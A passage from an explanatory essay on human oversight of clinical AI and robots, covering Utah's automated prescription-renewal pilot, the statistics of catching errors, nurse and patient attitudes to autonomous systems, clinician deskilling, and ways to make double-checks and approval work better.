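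Oversight is even harder at home. Borenstein and colleagues give the example of a powered exoskeleton that families can rent for a disabled child. A hospital can require a parent to stay in the room during therapy, but nobody can enforce that at home, and a parent who had to watch constantly might find the device too burdensome to use. A design that is safe only under constant supervision is therefore unsuitable for most homes.

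### Prescription renewals in Utah

A pilot programme in Utah requires less human approval as its software handles more cases. The state and the company Doctronic announced in January 2026 that Doctronic's software would renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The programme covers about 190 common medicines and excludes injections and drugs for pain management and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the software can renew medicines in the class by itself, but it refers uncertain cases to a doctor.

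Renewals are a reasonable place to try this, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and running out of tablets can also harm the patient. But a renewal is still a clinical decision, because a dose that suited a patient last year may be too high now that her kidneys are failing.

Before the pilot, Doctronic reported that its software's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This is the company's own figure and comes from a different task. The pilot's results would be more useful, especially how many of the 250 renewals the physicians changed and why.

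Even if the physicians found no errors in 250 cases, the true rate of errors they would recognise could be as high as about 1.2%. If they recognise only 60% of errors, the overall rate could be as high as about 2%, or 200 wrong renewals in every 10,000. A rarer danger, such as a harmful drug combination that affects one patient in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of appearing among the first 250.

Later checks may also find problems slowly. If a doctor reviews a random share of the renewals after they go out, then on average

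wrong renewals up to and including the first one caught = 1 / (share reviewed × chance of recognising an error)

If reviewers check 5% of renewals and recognise 60% of the errors they see, the system will make on average 1 / (0.05 × 0.6), or about 33, errors by the time one is noticed. A more accurate system would take longer to make 33 errors, but just as many patients would be affected before anyone noticed. Reviewing more of the riskier renewals, such as those for patients who take several drugs, would help more than reviewing the same number at random.

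Kim requires explicit approval for each increase in a robot's autonomy, and a return to an earlier stage if the robot's performance gets worse. A programme like this needs that safeguard. For prescription renewals, it could mean requiring a doctor's approval again after a software update or a change in prescribing guidelines, until the system has passed a new set of cases.

### What nurses and patients would accept

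The people who work most closely with these machines want more human control than the Utah pilot provides. *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement, Professional Accountability* (Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven focus groups with 38 intensive care nurses from two hospitals in Istanbul. The nurses discussed five scenarios, including one in which an AI system gives persuasive but misleading advice.

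The nurses would accept AI advice only if they could question, verify, delay or override it. Several objected to robots giving medication, touching patients or working with children unsupervised. One said, "The robot should not enter the patient's room when I am not there." They also connected authority with blame, since the nurse, not the software, will be held responsible for following bad advice.

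The nurses welcomed help with paperwork, transport, heavy physical work and calculating doses, as long as they stayed in control. Staying in control is difficult when a system calculates doses. If a nurse accepts a wrong calculation without checking it, it does as much harm as a robot giving the wrong dose, and the clinicians in the experiments checked poorly.

Thirty-five of the 38 participants had never or rarely used AI for problems in intensive care, so they were mostly predicting their own behaviour. One said she always feels she must check everything. She may well do so, but in the evacuation study, people in a real building behaved differently from others who took part on a screen.

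In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Of these patients, 56% were quite or extremely willing to have an operation in which a robot performed some actions by itself. A little under half were that willing if the robot controlled the instruments, and 14% if it controlled decisions that could leave them disabled.

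All 50 participants expected the surgeon to be physically present. Some also saw that robots could bring surgery to places without surgeons, which would be hard to reconcile with requiring a surgeon's presence. Almost all (98%) wanted to know beforehand how the surgeon would use the robot, and 74% wanted to know how the surgeon would handle a system failure. Some compared this disclosure to being told that a trainee would take part.

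These choices were hypothetical, and the interviewers began by describing the technology's benefits, which may have made people more willing. Only some of the 572 patients the researchers approached agreed to an interview, and those who did may also have been unusually interested in robots.

The patients feared that surgeons who rely on robots could lose the skill to take over. Wu and colleagues consider this fear justified and cite evidence from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported that after Polish clinics introduced AI, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, down from 28%. The study was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. If the effect is real, a surgeon who does not regularly operate without the robot will reassure patients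 more than she protects them.

### Ways to make checking work better

A second person can catch errors that the first one misses. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, the AI Act requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for medical devices.

A second check helps more when it is independent of the first. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw wrong predictions missed 41% of needed treatments. If two such clinicians made unrelated mistakes, both would miss about 17% (0.41 × 0.41), but in practice the same wrong prediction would probably mislead both. A colleague who decided without seeing the prediction might miss 31%, as clinicians without AI did, and both would then miss about 13% (0.41 × 0.31). The real figure would be higher than 13% because some patients are difficult for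 everyone to diagnose.

Hospitals find it hard to make a second check independent of the first. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched nurses giving medicines in an Australian children's hospital. The nurses usually did the required second check, but the second nurse almost always knew the first nurse's answer already. The researchers found no clear link between these checks and fewer errors. A machine could keep the second check independent by hiding its own answer and the first nurse's until the second nurse has entered one. This takes staff time, so it is best kept for irreversible actions.

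Another common proposal is for the system to explain its predictions. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 clinicians in an earlier randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI, and predictions from a deliberately biased model reduced this by about 11 percentage points. When the system also highlighted the parts of the x-ray that had influenced its prediction, the reduction was about 9 points, and this small improvement could have been due to chance. The highlighted areas were often irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians. Other kinds of explanation may work better, but a manufacturer would need to test them in cases where the system's advice is wrong.

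Test cases with known errors can measure how well an approver is checking and may also keep her alert. Airport security systems already insert images of weapons into x-rays of real bags, then tell the screener whether she found them. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people miss fewer rare targets afterwards. This evidence comes from visual searches and may not apply equally to approving prescriptions or ambulance calls.

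The measurement is useful even if operators do not become more alert. If a call-centre operator catches 35 of 50 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably between about 56% and 81%, and the centre can use that range to decide how many robots she should oversee. If she approves a planted error, the software must stop it from reaching a patient. The tests should also resemble the cases operators get wrong, such as a recording of a woman on the floor who says clearly that she is fine and a minute later cannot say what day it is.
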